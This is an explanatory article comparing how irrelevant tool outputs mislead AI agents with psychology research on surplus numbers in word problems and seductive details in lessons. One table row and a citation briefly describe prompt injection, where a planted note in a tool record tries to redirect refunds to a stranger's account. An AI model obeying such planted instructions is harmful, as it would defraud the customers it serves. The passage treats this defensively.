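# Irrelevant tool outputs and AI agents: what research on human word problems predicts

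## What are irrelevant tool outputs, and why compare agents with students?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it either calls a tool, such as a search engine or a customer database, or gives its answer. The text a tool returns is called the tool output, and it becomes input to the next step. Much of that text is irrelevant to the task. For example, a search can return ten pages when one would be enough, and a customer lookup can return everything the shop has on file. Irrelevant text can lead an agent to a wrong answer or action even when the output also contains everything the agent needs.

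Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty in people since at least the 1970s. Some gave children and adults arithmetic problems that included an unnecessary number. Others added entertaining digressions to lessons and tested what students learned. Their work suggests hypotheses about which irrelevant text does harm and which remedies help, and we can now test these on agents.

### How a tool output enters the context and stays there

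Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". A program called the harness sends the model instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which contains a tool's name and input values. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text so far and sends it all back to the model.

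A retail transcript in *LifeMem* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse experience, shows a short run of the loop. A customer gives their name and zip code and says which order they want to return. The agent calls one tool to find the customer's ID, another to read the order and a third to book the return, then reports that it has finished. Each tool's output becomes part of the text the model receives at the next step.

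That text is the agent's context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that model calls are stateless, so the harness has to supply the full context every time. An output that arrived at step 2 is normally still there at step 40. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) points out that search results and document snippets can come to dominate the context over a long run.

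Park and colleagues also measured how much of this text agents go on to use in coding, command-line and document-search tasks. They counted a line of output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. By this measure, agents used 27% of tool-output tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 36% of outputs went entirely unused. The measure is rough and may overstate the waste, because an agent can usefully read a file, rule it out and never mention it again. But the measure would have to be very far off for the agent to have needed most of that text.

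Tool outputs stay in the context by default, but a harness can summarise a long history or delete parts of it. For example, Anthropic offers developers a feature that clears stale tool calls and results as the context nears its size limit.

### One refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund order 4417, a kettle. The shop's agent looks the customer up and gets this record back:

- Order 4417: kettle, $38, delivered, paid by Visa
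- Order 4402: toaster, $52, delivered, paid by Visa
- Order 4431: desk lamp, $24, in transit, paid by Visa
- Loyalty balance: 1,150 points
- Shipping estimate for the lamp: 3 days

The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a payment method. The correct call is 4417, $38, Visa.

The example is invented, but it resembles tests that researchers use. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where the return tool requires an order number, the item numbers and a payment method. They check that the shop's database ends the conversation in the one correct state and that the agent told the customer everything they needed to know. A retail task in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) includes other orders and another user's account as distractors, the usual word for irrelevant content that an experimenter adds on purpose.

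An agent could wrongly refund $52 here, or $114, the total of all three orders. Either would be an intrusion error, which is a wrong answer or action that visibly uses the distractor. *FAMA* (2026), a study of failures in tool-using agents, lists a closely related fault in which the agent takes the wrong value from a large or messy tool output even though the right one is present.

### The removal test

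Irrelevant content here means true, harmless content that can be removed without changing the task's correct outcome. The toaster is irrelevant because deleting it from the record leaves the correct refund at $38 to the Visa card. The agent does need the kettle's price to fill in the amount, so that price is relevant. Relevance depends only on the correct outcome, so the toaster is still irrelevant if deleting it changes what the agent does, and such a change shows a problem with the agent.

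Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the same test in reverse by adding one sentence to each of a set of school maths problems and checking by hand that the standard solution stayed the same. The test also distinguishes irrelevant context, which leaves the right response unchanged, from irrelevant tools. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) observes that an irrelevant tool changes what a model should do, because the right response is then to refuse the call.

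Whether a piece of text is relevant depends on the request and the rules. If the customer had written "refund my cheapest delivered order", the agent would need the toaster's price. The rules of τ-bench allow a refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so a gift card on file can matter there in a way that loyalty points in the kettle case do not. If the record gives the kettle's price twice, each copy counts as irrelevant when the removal test is applied to it alone, even though the agent needs one of them. It makes sense to remove all copies together.

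Content can also make the answer easier to find without changing it, as a worked example of an earlier refund might. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a filter to make sure that no distractor helped with the task, and dropped 2.7% of their dataset. Their distractors lowered the average score of every model they tested.

The test also needs a correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote their customers' instructions until they were confident that only one final database state was possible. A market overview has no single correct version, so two sensible people could disagree about what an agent writing one should have ignored. Even when the correct outcome is clear, the test relies on hindsight. An agent halfway through debugging a program often cannot tell whether a line in a log will matter ten steps later.

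Three other faults in tool outputs look similar from a distance and call for different behaviour:

| Content of the output | In the refund example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The toaster, the lamp and the points come back with the kettle | Use the kettle order and leave the rest alone |
| False | The record gives the kettle's price as $83 | Check the price against another source |
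| Missing | The record breaks off before the kettle order | Call the tool again, or ask |
| Planted instruction | A note in the record tells the agent to send all refunds to a stranger's account | Refuse to follow it |

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) argues that the wrong response to a fault can do as much harm as no response. This also applies to irrelevant content. An agent that mistook the toaster for a malfunction and repeated the lookup would get the toaster again. Planted instructions differ from the other cases because somebody intends the harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an attacker who inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in.

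Experiments do not always separate irrelevant tool outputs from other kinds of tool noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool noise into failed calls, incomplete responses, erroneous outputs, misleading signals and redundant information, but its main results give each model a single tool-noise score on each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A fall in that score is evidence of fragility, but the score alone does not show how much of the fall irrelevant content caused.

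### The same choice in a word problem

In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, Hickendorff (2021) gave Dutch pupils a problem roughly like this: 684 riders from 10 countries start a cycling race, and 248 drop out. How many finish? The answer is 684 − 248 = 436. The number of countries isn't needed and is fairly easy to ignore.

Another of her problems contains a more misleading number. Linda earns 37 euros a day for 4 days, then spends 24 euros on a boxed set of 3 DVDs. The pupil has to work out how much of her pay is left. The answer is 4 × 37 − 24 = 124 euros, but a pupil who takes 24 euros as the price of each DVD will subtract 72 and get 76. The 3 is next to a number it could plausibly multiply, much as the toaster's $52 is in the same column as the kettle's $38. The 3 and the $52 are both on-topic distractors, meaning they resemble the task in subject, names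 or type of quantity.

Linda's problem takes only simple arithmetic and the refund takes none, but both require selecting the relevant information first. In the usual account, which Hickendorff follows, a solver first builds a situation model, a mental representation of what is happening in the story, and then translates it into a mathematical model, the calculation to work out. Similarly, the agent must establish which order the customer means and then fill the three slots of the refund call. The slots offer little protection against a wrong selection. In τ-bench, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile triggers an error, but the software does not detect when a valid order number is the wrong one.

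### Two traditions of research on people

Research on word problems grew out of mathematics education. In their review *Word problems*, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) explain that textbooks generally imply that every number in a problem is relevant, while real-life problems contain plenty of irrelevant information. A pupil can therefore do well at school by spotting a keyword and inserting the numbers, without picturing the situation. A surplus number makes that shortcut risky, so researchers add one and compare performance on problems with and without it. They sometimes also ask which pupils cope best. Hickendorff, for instance, gave 48 problems to 444 pupils in grades three to six and also measured their reading comprehension, non-verbal reasoning and working memory.

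The other tradition studies lessons, which teachers and textbook writers often enliven with anecdotes, jokes and pictures. Psychologists call the irrelevant ones seductive details. *Inconsistent seduction* quotes Harp and Mayer's definition of them as "interesting but irrelevant details" added to liven up a passage. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, used a text on how coral reefs form, with digressions on what corals are good for. In the basic design, one group reads the plain text, another reads it with the digressions, and both take the same test on how reefs form. The extra material can also be narration or decorative pictures, as *Punchline with(out) purpose* notes. Unlike a surplus number, a seductive detail need not look as if it belongs in the answer. It attracts attention because it is interesting,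 and any harm appears in what the reader understood and remembered.

### How far the comparison can go

Mathematics educators have objected to reading too much into the likeness between language models and students. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) argue that the process behind a model's answer "differs entirely" from a student's. On their account, a language model produces one probable token after another and never builds the situation model that a student can build. Yet they also report that language models make some of the same errors as students, and they liken the models' method to direct translation, the shortcut in which pupils go straight from numbers and keywords to an equation.

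Their evidence for the shared errors is stronger than their evidence about the process, because they tested models by their answers, and answers alone cannot settle what a model represents internally. We can compare students with agents without settling that question, because the two tasks share a structure, so a finding about students yields a prediction about agents that an experiment could refute.

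Anthropic makes a bolder comparison, likening a model's "attention budget" to human working memory. It attributes the limit to the way these models relate every token to every other. A context of n tokens has n² such pairs, so ten times the text means a hundred times the pairs. The analogy is useful but a weak basis for predictions, because working memory holds a few items at once, while a model has its whole context available at every step. The settings also differ. A pupil reads one short text and writes down one number, while the real-world agent runs that Park and colleagues examined averaged more than 80 steps, with outputs accumulating along the way. An agent can also transfer money by mistake.

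### Effect sizes and paired tests

Studies of people usually report harm as an effect size, written g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual scores spread around their group's average:

g = (average with details − average without details) ÷ pooled standard deviation

If students who read the plain coral text average 14 points out of 20, those who read the version with digressions average 12, and the standard deviation is 4 in both groups, then g = (12 − 14) ÷ 4 = −0.5. Another experiment, marked out of 100, with averages of 70 and 60 and a standard deviation of 20, would also give −0.5. The measure is useful mainly because it lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, as the statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. Strictly,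 g includes a correction for small samples, which would shrink −0.5 to about −0.48 with ten students per group.

By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large, whether the effect is positive or negative. *Effectiveness of virtual laboratory in engineering education*, a pooled analysis of teaching experiments, uses these thresholds. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.5 means that the average student who read the text with digressions scored higher than only about 31% of those who read the plain text.

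Studies of agents more often use a paired test: the same task with and without the distractor, everything else being equal. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) does this with tools, putting the same question to a model with a tool available and without it, so that any change in how often the model answers comes from the tool alone. For the refund agent, imagine 20 requests, each run once with a record that holds only the order in question and once with the full record:

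| | Right with the full record | Wrong with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the short record | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong with the short record | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets 18 of 20 requests right with the short record and 15 with the full one, so accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. Papers report such a drop either as 15 percentage points or as one sixth in relative terms. Someone who saw only the full-record runs might blame the surplus text for all five failures, although one of those requests also fails with the short record.

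Agents vary from run to run, which may be why one request succeeds only with the full record. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. A single pair of runs therefore proves little, so a careful tester runs both versions many times. Repetition is much easier with agents than with students, because an agent without a stored memory starts every run afresh, while a student who rereads the coral text has already seen it.

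An effect size of g = −0.5 can't be directly compared with a 15-point drop in accuracy, because the effect size depends on how much students differ from one another, while the drop depends on how hard the tasks were to begin with. Findings about people can therefore suggest which distractors should hurt an agent more than others, but not how many points it will lose.

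## How do irrelevant numbers mislead people solving word problems?

On average, children in grades one to six do worse on a word problem when it contains information they don't need. One likely reason is that they get into the habit at school of using every number in a problem. Some psychologists have argued that an irrelevant number can mislead skilled adults too, but larger experiments have not confirmed this.

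### From the story to the answer

Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) gave adults problems like this one. Alexis, an architect, picks up 16 sketches and takes the elevator to a meeting. She rides 7 floors, and each floor is 9 feet tall. How many feet does she travel? The answer is 7 × 9 = 63, and the number of sketches is irrelevant.

To get there, a solver has to do four things:

1. Read the text. The sketches add a few words and one more number to take in.
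2. Picture the situation. Alexis is in an elevator, holding some sketches. There is nothing wrong with picturing the sketches, which really are part of the story.
3. Choose the quantities and the operation. The distance depends on the number of floors and the height of each, so the solver needs to multiply 7 by 9. Someone who puts 16 in place of one of them gets 112 or 144.
4. Calculate. A solver who has correctly settled on 7 × 9 could still slip, because 16 happens to be 7 + 9. Having just read "16", the solver might give the sum instead of the product.

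A solver who has pictured the scene has a good reason to leave out the 16 at step 3, because carrying more sketches would not take Alexis any higher. Eye-tracking studies that Daroczy and colleagues reviewed suggest that people often take the keyword shortcut instead, which gives them no such reason to leave it out. In this problem, the keyword is "each", which cues multiplication.

Hickendorff describes the shortcut as filling the empty slots of a familiar type of problem. If 136 people at a party are "distributed" in groups of four, the word suggests division, and the pupil puts 136 and 4 into the two slots. The method is quick and works as long as there are as many numbers as slots. The elevator problem has three numbers for two slots, so there are three possible pairs, and the keyword doesn't show which one is right. A fourth number would make six pairs.

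### How much harder the problems become

The best estimate of how much irrelevant information lowers children's scores comes from a meta-analysis by Vessonen, Dahlberg and colleagues (2024), *Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance*. It pooled the results of 69 studies to find out what makes word problems hard in grades one to six. Ten of the studies compared problems with and without irrelevant information, and they supplied 65 effect sizes. The pooled effect, reported in the paper's supplement, is g = −0.59 (95% interval −0.91 to −0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an average score on the problems with irrelevant information would beat only about 28% of the scores on the problems without it.

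That estimate includes outliers, results far from the rest that can distort an average. In the paper's abstract, the reliable effects across all the factors range from 0.39 to 4.26. The main estimate for irrelevant information should therefore be at least 0.39, which is still more than a small effect.

The supplement also allows a comparison with other features that might make a word problem hard. In this table, a negative g means that children did worse when the problem had the feature:

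| Feature of the problem | g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs real-world judgement | −4.26 | −5.81 to −2.70 | 5 |
| Wording suggests the wrong operation | −1.04 | −1.38 to −0.69 | 18 |
| Unknown is the first quantity, not the last | −0.99 | −1.42 to −0.56 | 14 |
| Needs several operations, not one | −0.92 | −1.61 to −0.23 | 6 |
| Contains irrelevant information | −0.59 | −0.91 to −0.27 | 10 |
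| Compares two quantities instead of changing one | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 | 16 |
| Needs multiplication or division, not addition or subtraction | −0.26 | −0.78 to 0.27 | 12 |
| Has a familiar or personalised story | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 12 |

Irrelevant information ranks fifth among the features that make word problems difficult. *Mathematical word problem-solving performance and different task characteristics*, the University of Helsinki's summary of the findings for teachers, names the top four as the most challenging and leaves out irrelevant information. However, the interval for irrelevant information lies entirely inside the interval for problems with several operations, so these data do not show which of the two is harder.

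The very large effect at the top rests on only seven effect sizes, but Hickendorff's example of this kind of problem shows how it could arise. Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from the same school. How far apart do they live? Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9, which is right only if the two homes lie in the same direction from the school, and the problem doesn't state that. Both numbers are relevant here, but the error resembles using a surplus number because the pupil has again put numbers into a calculation without picturing the situation.

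The effects also vary widely around the average of −0.59, so it makes little sense to expect the same loss from every irrelevant number or in every classroom. The standard deviation of the true effects, meaning what studies would find if chance played no part, is estimated in the supplement at 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −1.5 and +0.3, and irrelevant information would do no harm in about one case in ten.

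Hickendorff's own results are among the smaller effects. Her Dutch pupils solved 48.8% of one-step problems without a surplus number and 45.0% of those with one. On two-step problems, such as the one about Linda's wages, they solved 35.6% and 32.2%. Dividing these gaps by the standard deviations in her paper gives effect sizes of about −0.12 and −0.11.

She concluded that the surplus numbers had not made the problems harder, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). But her data don't rule out a modest harm. The average was lower with the surplus number in all four grades, for both one-step and two-step problems. The largest drop was in grade five, from 65.1% to 57.6% on one-step problems. Her method also had trouble detecting much bigger differences, since even the 13-point gap between one-step and two-step problems was not significant in one of her analyses.

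Two American experiments with older pupils did find a reliable loss of accuracy. Muth (1984), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 200 sixth-graders problems modelled on a national test. She added unnecessary information to some problems and made the grammar of others more complex. The unnecessary information lowered accuracy, but the complex grammar had no significant effect. This suggests that unnecessary information causes errors after the reading stage, although even more complex sentences might have lowered accuracy too. Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, found a similar loss among 140 eighth-graders, so pupils don't simply outgrow the difficulty by the end of primary school.

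### Which pupils have the most trouble

In her doctoral defence lecture, *Understanding mathematical word problem-solving skills among elementary schoolers through meta-analyses*, Vessonen (2025) offered two explanations for why some kinds of word problem are harder than others. They may strain a child's mental processing more, or children may use unhelpful strategies. Muth favoured the first explanation for problems with surplus information, arguing that the extra information can place a heavy demand on children's limited processing capacity.

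There is only weak evidence that surplus information is especially hard on children with poor working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), as we would expect if strain were the main cause. Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016), in *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, assessed 701 second-graders in the autumn and gave them word problems the following spring. Working memory, language ability and earlier skill at arithmetic and word problems all predicted success, both with and without irrelevant information.

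Non-verbal reasoning, the ability to spot patterns and work out rules without relying on words, predicted success on problems with irrelevant information but not on problems without it. A typical test of this ability shows a pattern with a piece missing and asks the child to pick the piece that completes it. No other predictor differed between the two kinds of problem. This difference makes sense if the hard part is working out how the quantities relate, because a child who sees those relations can also see which number is irrelevant.

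The link with reasoning is plausible but still unsettled. A predictor can be statistically significant for one kind of problem and not the other even when its true strength is much the same for both. Hickendorff tested the difference in strength directly and found none for non-verbal reasoning, working memory or reading comprehension. However, her pupils were older than the second-graders, and the surplus numbers had hurt their performance only a little, so there was less of a difference to explain.

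The position of the irrelevant information also matters. Wang's thesis, *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, found that it affected how well 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of maths difficulties did, even after controlling for their arithmetic, reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and grade. There was no sign that position mattered more for some of these children than for others. An experiment that always puts the irrelevant number in the same place could therefore over- or underestimate the harm it would do elsewhere in the problem.

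### The belief that every number must be used

Daroczy and colleagues describe an experiment that supports Vessonen's other explanation, unhelpful strategies. Researchers told 97 first- and second-graders that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children produced an answer from the numbers, which add up to 36, a believable age for a captain.

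The children were probably applying a rule they had learned at school, rather than concluding that livestock determines a captain's age. Most school problems have an answer, and using all the numbers is a reliable way to get it. Hundreds of exercises may have confirmed that rule. Muth also had students think aloud and found that they held several misconceptions about how to solve word problems.

The captain problem is limited as evidence because it has no correct answer, and a six-year-old may feel that an adult who asks a question expects a number. A child who answers 36 might still ignore the sketches in the elevator problem, which has a sensible calculation. Still, the experiment shows that children readily calculate without checking that the result means anything. An irrelevant number can do harm only if the solver uses it or loses track of the relevant ones because of it, and a child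 who expects every number to matter is more likely to use it.

This account could also explain why Hickendorff's pupils coped so well. She points out that Dutch schools teach maths largely through realistic situations, so their pupils may have met a wider variety of problems than children elsewhere. Children who have often seen numbers they didn't need have less reason to think that every number matters. This is plausible, but she tested only Dutch pupils, so her study can't confirm it. Each of her problems also contained only one surplus number, and she suggests testing problems with more.

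Both explanations can be true, because a pupil who believes that every number matters will try to keep all of them in mind, which adds to the strain. Shorter problems would ease the strain, but correcting the false belief would take teaching. Vessonen recommends showing children explicitly how to solve the more demanding kinds of problem.

### Do 16 sketches mislead adults?

Mattarella-Micke and Beilock proposed that the 16 could cause errors when the solver calculates 7 × 9, even though few adults would mistake sketches for floors or feet. Adults mostly remember such products instead of working them out. According to one model of mental arithmetic, seeing 7 and 9 together brings several remembered answers to mind, including their product, 63, and their sum, 16, and the person gives the strongest one. Having just read 16 could strengthen that wrong answer.

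They combined this with a finding about reading. People are quicker to confirm that a story mentioned a sweatshirt if they read that a character put it on than if they read that the character took it off. Objects that stay with the main character seem to be easier to recall. So the number 16 should interfere more if Alexis picks up 16 sketches than if she sets them aside. It should also interfere more than a number such as 15, which is about as large but is not the sum of 7 and 9.

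In two experiments, Mattarella-Micke and Beilock found, as predicted, that people made more multiplication errors when the character kept hold of the objects and the number of objects matched the sum. But the increase was only about 5%, and the experiments had just 38 and 21 participants. Each condition also seems to have used its own stories, so the results would have looked the same if the stories with "picked up 16" were harder for some other reason.

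Jarosz and Jaeger (2019), in *Inconsistent operations*, ran three experiments and rotated the stories through the conditions. On multiplication problems, it made no difference whether the character kept the objects or put them down, but on division problems, people made more errors if the character put them down. Suppose a museum guide puts down 15 maps and then collects $56 from visitors who each paid $7. The number of visitors is 56 ÷ 7 = 8. Jarosz and Jaeger argued that "put down" hints at subtraction, which gets in the way of dividing. The effect remained when they removed the irrelevant numbers, so they attributed the errors to the wording rather than the numbers.

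In one of the three experiments, participants were told that they might have to recall any number in the story. The wording then caused more division errors, especially among people with low working memory. Adults who have a reason to remember every number may become more like the pupils who think they need them all. The other two experiments showed no such link, so this result is only suggestive.

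A Canadian team then ran two much larger experiments with university students, again rotating the stories. They found neither effect:

| Experiments | Participants | Character keeps the objects (multiplication) | Character puts the objects aside (division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattarella-Micke and Beilock, two | 38 and 21 | More errors if the number is the sum | Not analysed |
| Jarosz and Jaeger, three | 66, 94 and 100 | No difference | More errors |
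| Canadian team, two | 205 and 359 | No difference | No difference |

The first Canadian experiment used the same four combinations as the original. The number either was or wasn't the sum, and it was attached to objects that the character either kept or put aside. The team reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 12 times as likely if keeping the objects made no difference as if it did, and about 11 times as likely if the choice of number made no difference. The original claim centred on an interaction between the two factors, but the results were about 7 times as likely if there was no interaction.

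The students' mistakes are even harder to reconcile with the theory. If the surplus number works by bringing the sum to mind, some students should have given the sum as their answer, such as 16 in Alexis's problem. Among about 18,000 answers to multiplication problems across the two experiments, the team could identify only ten in which a student had added instead of multiplying. Most of the multiplication errors they could classify were ordinary slips, such as giving 48 for 9 × 6.

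By far the most common mistake was multiplying when the problem called for division, which happened 706 times. The team thought this was probably because they had set twice as many multiplication problems as division problems. If so, the students had come to expect multiplication and used it where it didn't fit, much as children whose textbooks include only necessary numbers may try to use every number in a problem that has extra ones.

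The Canadian experiments were not exact copies, because the team could not obtain the original problems and had to write their own. They also showed each problem all at once, while the earlier researchers had shown the irrelevant part first, which might make it more prominent. That difference is unlikely to explain the failure to find the original effect, because Jarosz and Jaeger also showed the irrelevant part first and did not find the effect. The original claim now looks doubtful, and other experiments have yet to confirm the claim about division.

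These results don't show that irrelevant content is harmless to adults, because every version of the Canadian problems contained an irrelevant sentence and only its details changed. If the presence of that sentence had lowered the students' scores by ten percentage points in every version, comparing the versions would not have revealed the drop. To measure the harm, the team would have needed a version without the sentence.

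The second experiment came closer by replacing the number with the word "some". In one story, a model put polish on "5 fingers" or on "some fingers" before going to work. Students got 5.4% of the problems wrong with the number and 4.6% without it. The difference was barely significant by the usual test (p = 0.04), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by nearly 8 to 1. Any harm from the number itself was therefore very small, at least for these students. Across the two experiments, the team excluded 104 people who got fewer than half the problems right, and they may have been the most easily misled.

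The irrelevant numbers in these problems were also easy to leave out of the calculation, because sketches, maps and painted fingers are nothing like the quantities the solver needs. The experiments tested whether a surplus number disrupts the recall of an arithmetic fact, but barely tested whether adults can choose between similar quantities. Problems that include Linda's 3 DVDs or a second price in a list would test that better.

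Probability problems come closer to such a test. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. Eight of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the healthy people. What share of the people who test positive have the disease? The answer is 8 out of 103, and the total of 1,000 is not needed. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites an experiment in which irrelevant numbers did not impair performance on problems laid out clearly in whole numbers like these. It also cites evidence that unnecessary descriptive words do impair performance, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Yet the review notes that one very common error is to use the total for the whole group, which here would give 8 out of 1,000.

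## When do interesting but irrelevant details harm learning?

Interesting but irrelevant details usually make students learn slightly less from a lesson. The harm tends to be greatest for beginners, though some experiments have found none. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The details may use up attention or mental capacity, or they may give students the wrong idea of what the lesson is about.

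### The lightning lesson

In 1989, Garner, Gillingham and White tested a 162-word text about insects. They added three entertaining sentences to one version, including one about how a click beetle flips itself the right way up. According to *Inconsistent seduction*, 93% of people who read the plain version listed all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read the version with the added details. However, the drop did not recur when Garner's team tested seventh-graders, as Johnston (2002) points out in *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts*.

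Many later experiments have used the lesson on how lightning forms in *How seductive details do their damage* (Harp and Mayer, 1998). The plain version explains the process in about 550 words. Warm, moist air rises and condenses into a cloud. Raindrops and ice crystals fall and create downdrafts, and the opposing air currents build up electrical charge. Negative particles sink to the bottom of the cloud and then rush to the ground. The other version adds about 150 words on the damage lightning does. Students then write down what they remember (recall) and answer questions that require them to apply the explanation (transfer).

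In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) ran a German version online, mostly with undergraduates. One added detail was a photograph of a beach, with a caption calling swimmers "sitting ducks" for lightning. Everyone had six and a half minutes to study. The 60 people who saw no added details recalled an average of 2.56 out of nine main ideas, and the 58 who saw them without further guidance recalled 1.77 (g = −0.53). Transfer scores were 27.3 and 26.4 out of 41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

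A weakness of this design is that the version with details is also longer, so students may remember less of the explanation because they have more to read. Johnston therefore wrote three versions of the lightning text and of another about white dwarf stars: a plain one, one with seductive details and one with boring details. Students recalled most from the plain texts, less from those with boring details and least from those with seductive details, so the extra text did some harm by itself and making it interesting added to the harm.

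### Three explanations

Harp and Mayer considered three ways in which the details might interfere with learning:

- **Distraction.** The details draw attention away from the explanation. A student who is looking at the swimmers is not reading about ice crystals.
- **Disruption.** The details come between one step and the next. The student reads about the air currents and the electrical charge but never connects them.
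- **Diversion.** The details call up the wrong background knowledge, such as what the student knows about accidents and injuries, and the student organises the text around it. The student then thinks the lesson is about what lightning causes, when it is about what causes lightning.

Harp and Mayer tested these as rival hypotheses, but Johnston argues that all three could happen together. Suppose a student reads about the swimmers and keeps them in mind, expecting them to matter later. Working memory is limited, so this leaves less room for the explanation. The student now has less attention for the next step and less to connect it to. After several such details, the student may remember lightning accidents best and so organize everything else around them.

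### Reading times

In a study of reading across several texts, Johnson, Braasch and Kreuz set out predictions about reading time. If the details distract, students should spend less time on the main text. If they disrupt, students should slow down on the sentence after a detail, where they have to return to the main topic. Diversion predicts no particular pattern.

There is evidence for both predictions. Lehman and colleagues found in 2007 that students spent less time on the main text when it contained irrelevant details, but read more slowly just after each one. In *Verbal ability and the processing of scientific text with seductive detail sentences*, 81 college students also spent longer on main-text sentences that followed a detail than on others. The slower reading fits disruption, although students who were still thinking about the detail would slow down too.

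Johnston's results suggest that distraction explains only part of the harm. When students expected to write down everything they remembered, those who read seductive details spent less time on the main text. In a second experiment, students expected only to judge whether particular sentences had appeared, and all three groups spent about the same time on the main text. Even so, students who had read either kind of detail correctly rejected 83% of the sentences that had not appeared, compared with 91% for those who had read the plain text.

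Irrelevant details take up time, which still matters when time is short. Kienitz and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Rey, which found more harm in studies that limited study time. In their own experiment, people who saw the details without guidance estimated that they had spent 22% of their time on those details, or nearly a minute and a half. The plain-text group could spend that time on the explanation.

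### Placement and students' own accounts

In their fourth experiment, Harp and Mayer varied where the details appeared in the lesson. Details did more harm at the beginning than at the end, which they took as evidence for diversion. A student who starts with the victims of lightning may read everything that follows as a text about accidents, while one who reaches them at the end already understands the subject.

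Later evidence about placement is hard to reconcile with Harp and Mayer's result. Sundararajan and Adesope pooled many experiments in 2020 and found especially large harm from details at the end (g = −0.70), according to *Seductive details*, a summary for teachers from Australian Catholic University. Studies that put details at the end may differ from other studies in many other ways, so Harp and Mayer's direct comparison is better evidence about placement, but it is only one experiment with one lesson.

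*When and how seductive details harm learning* (Bender, Renkl and Eitel, 2021) provides more direct evidence of what students were thinking. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 113 students during a lesson, then played the recordings back and asked the students to describe their thoughts at the time. Students reported diversion more often than distraction or disruption, and those who reported more diversion recalled less. This supports the diversion explanation, but students may find it easier to notice a stray thought about accidents than a missing link between two steps. Students who were struggling with the lesson for other reasons may also have been more likely to let their thoughts wander.

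Kienitz and colleagues tried to rule out disruption by telling one group to treat the formation and the consequences of lightning as separate topics. This advice should have helped if the harm comes from failed attempts to connect the two. The group recalled an average of 2.09 ideas, compared with 1.77 for people who saw the details without the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the researchers calculated that this comparison had a power of only 0.37, so it would probably have missed a real benefit.

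The same experiment provided better support for diversion. People who had been told that the details were irrelevant did about as well as the plain-text group. The researchers traced part of the benefit to perceived relevance, which is how much a reader thinks a piece of content matters. The time people spent on the details seems less important than what they thought the details were for. The group that kept the topics separate estimated spending 33% of its time on the details, more than any other group, yet it recalled no less than the group without advice.

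Diversion has the most direct support of the three explanations, but much of that support comes from one network of German researchers who often use the same lightning lesson.

### The average harm is small

Estimates of the average effect vary, and the most recent is the smallest. Sundararajan and Adesope's meta-analysis covered 58 papers and 7,521 learners and found an effect of g = −0.33. A newer meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), pooled 177 effect sizes from 50 studies and found g = −0.16.

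| Meta-analysis | Studies or papers | Average effect of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Rey (2012) | 39 | −0.30 on recall, −0.48 on transfer |
| Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) | 58 | −0.33 overall |
| *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026) | 50 | −0.16 overall |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.33 means that the average student who saw the details scored higher than about 37% of those who did not. For an effect of −0.16, the figure is about 44%, close to the 50% expected if the details made no difference.

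*Inconsistent seduction* raises the possibility that the older estimates were too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. In the 2026 analysis, the effect varied with sample size, which is often a sign of this problem but can have other causes. The two analyses also included different studies and combined them differently, so the drop from −0.33 to −0.16 doesn't show that students have become harder to distract.

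The results also varied widely. Of the 39 studies in Rey's analysis, 11 found harm, 13 had mixed results and 15 found none. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*, an account of the 2020 analysis, reports more harm when a detail stayed on the screen or appeared beside a useful diagram, and more on paper than in digital lessons. The harm was also larger when students could not control the pace. In mathematics and statistics, details seemed to help (g = 0.42), but that figure comes from only two experiments with 288 students.

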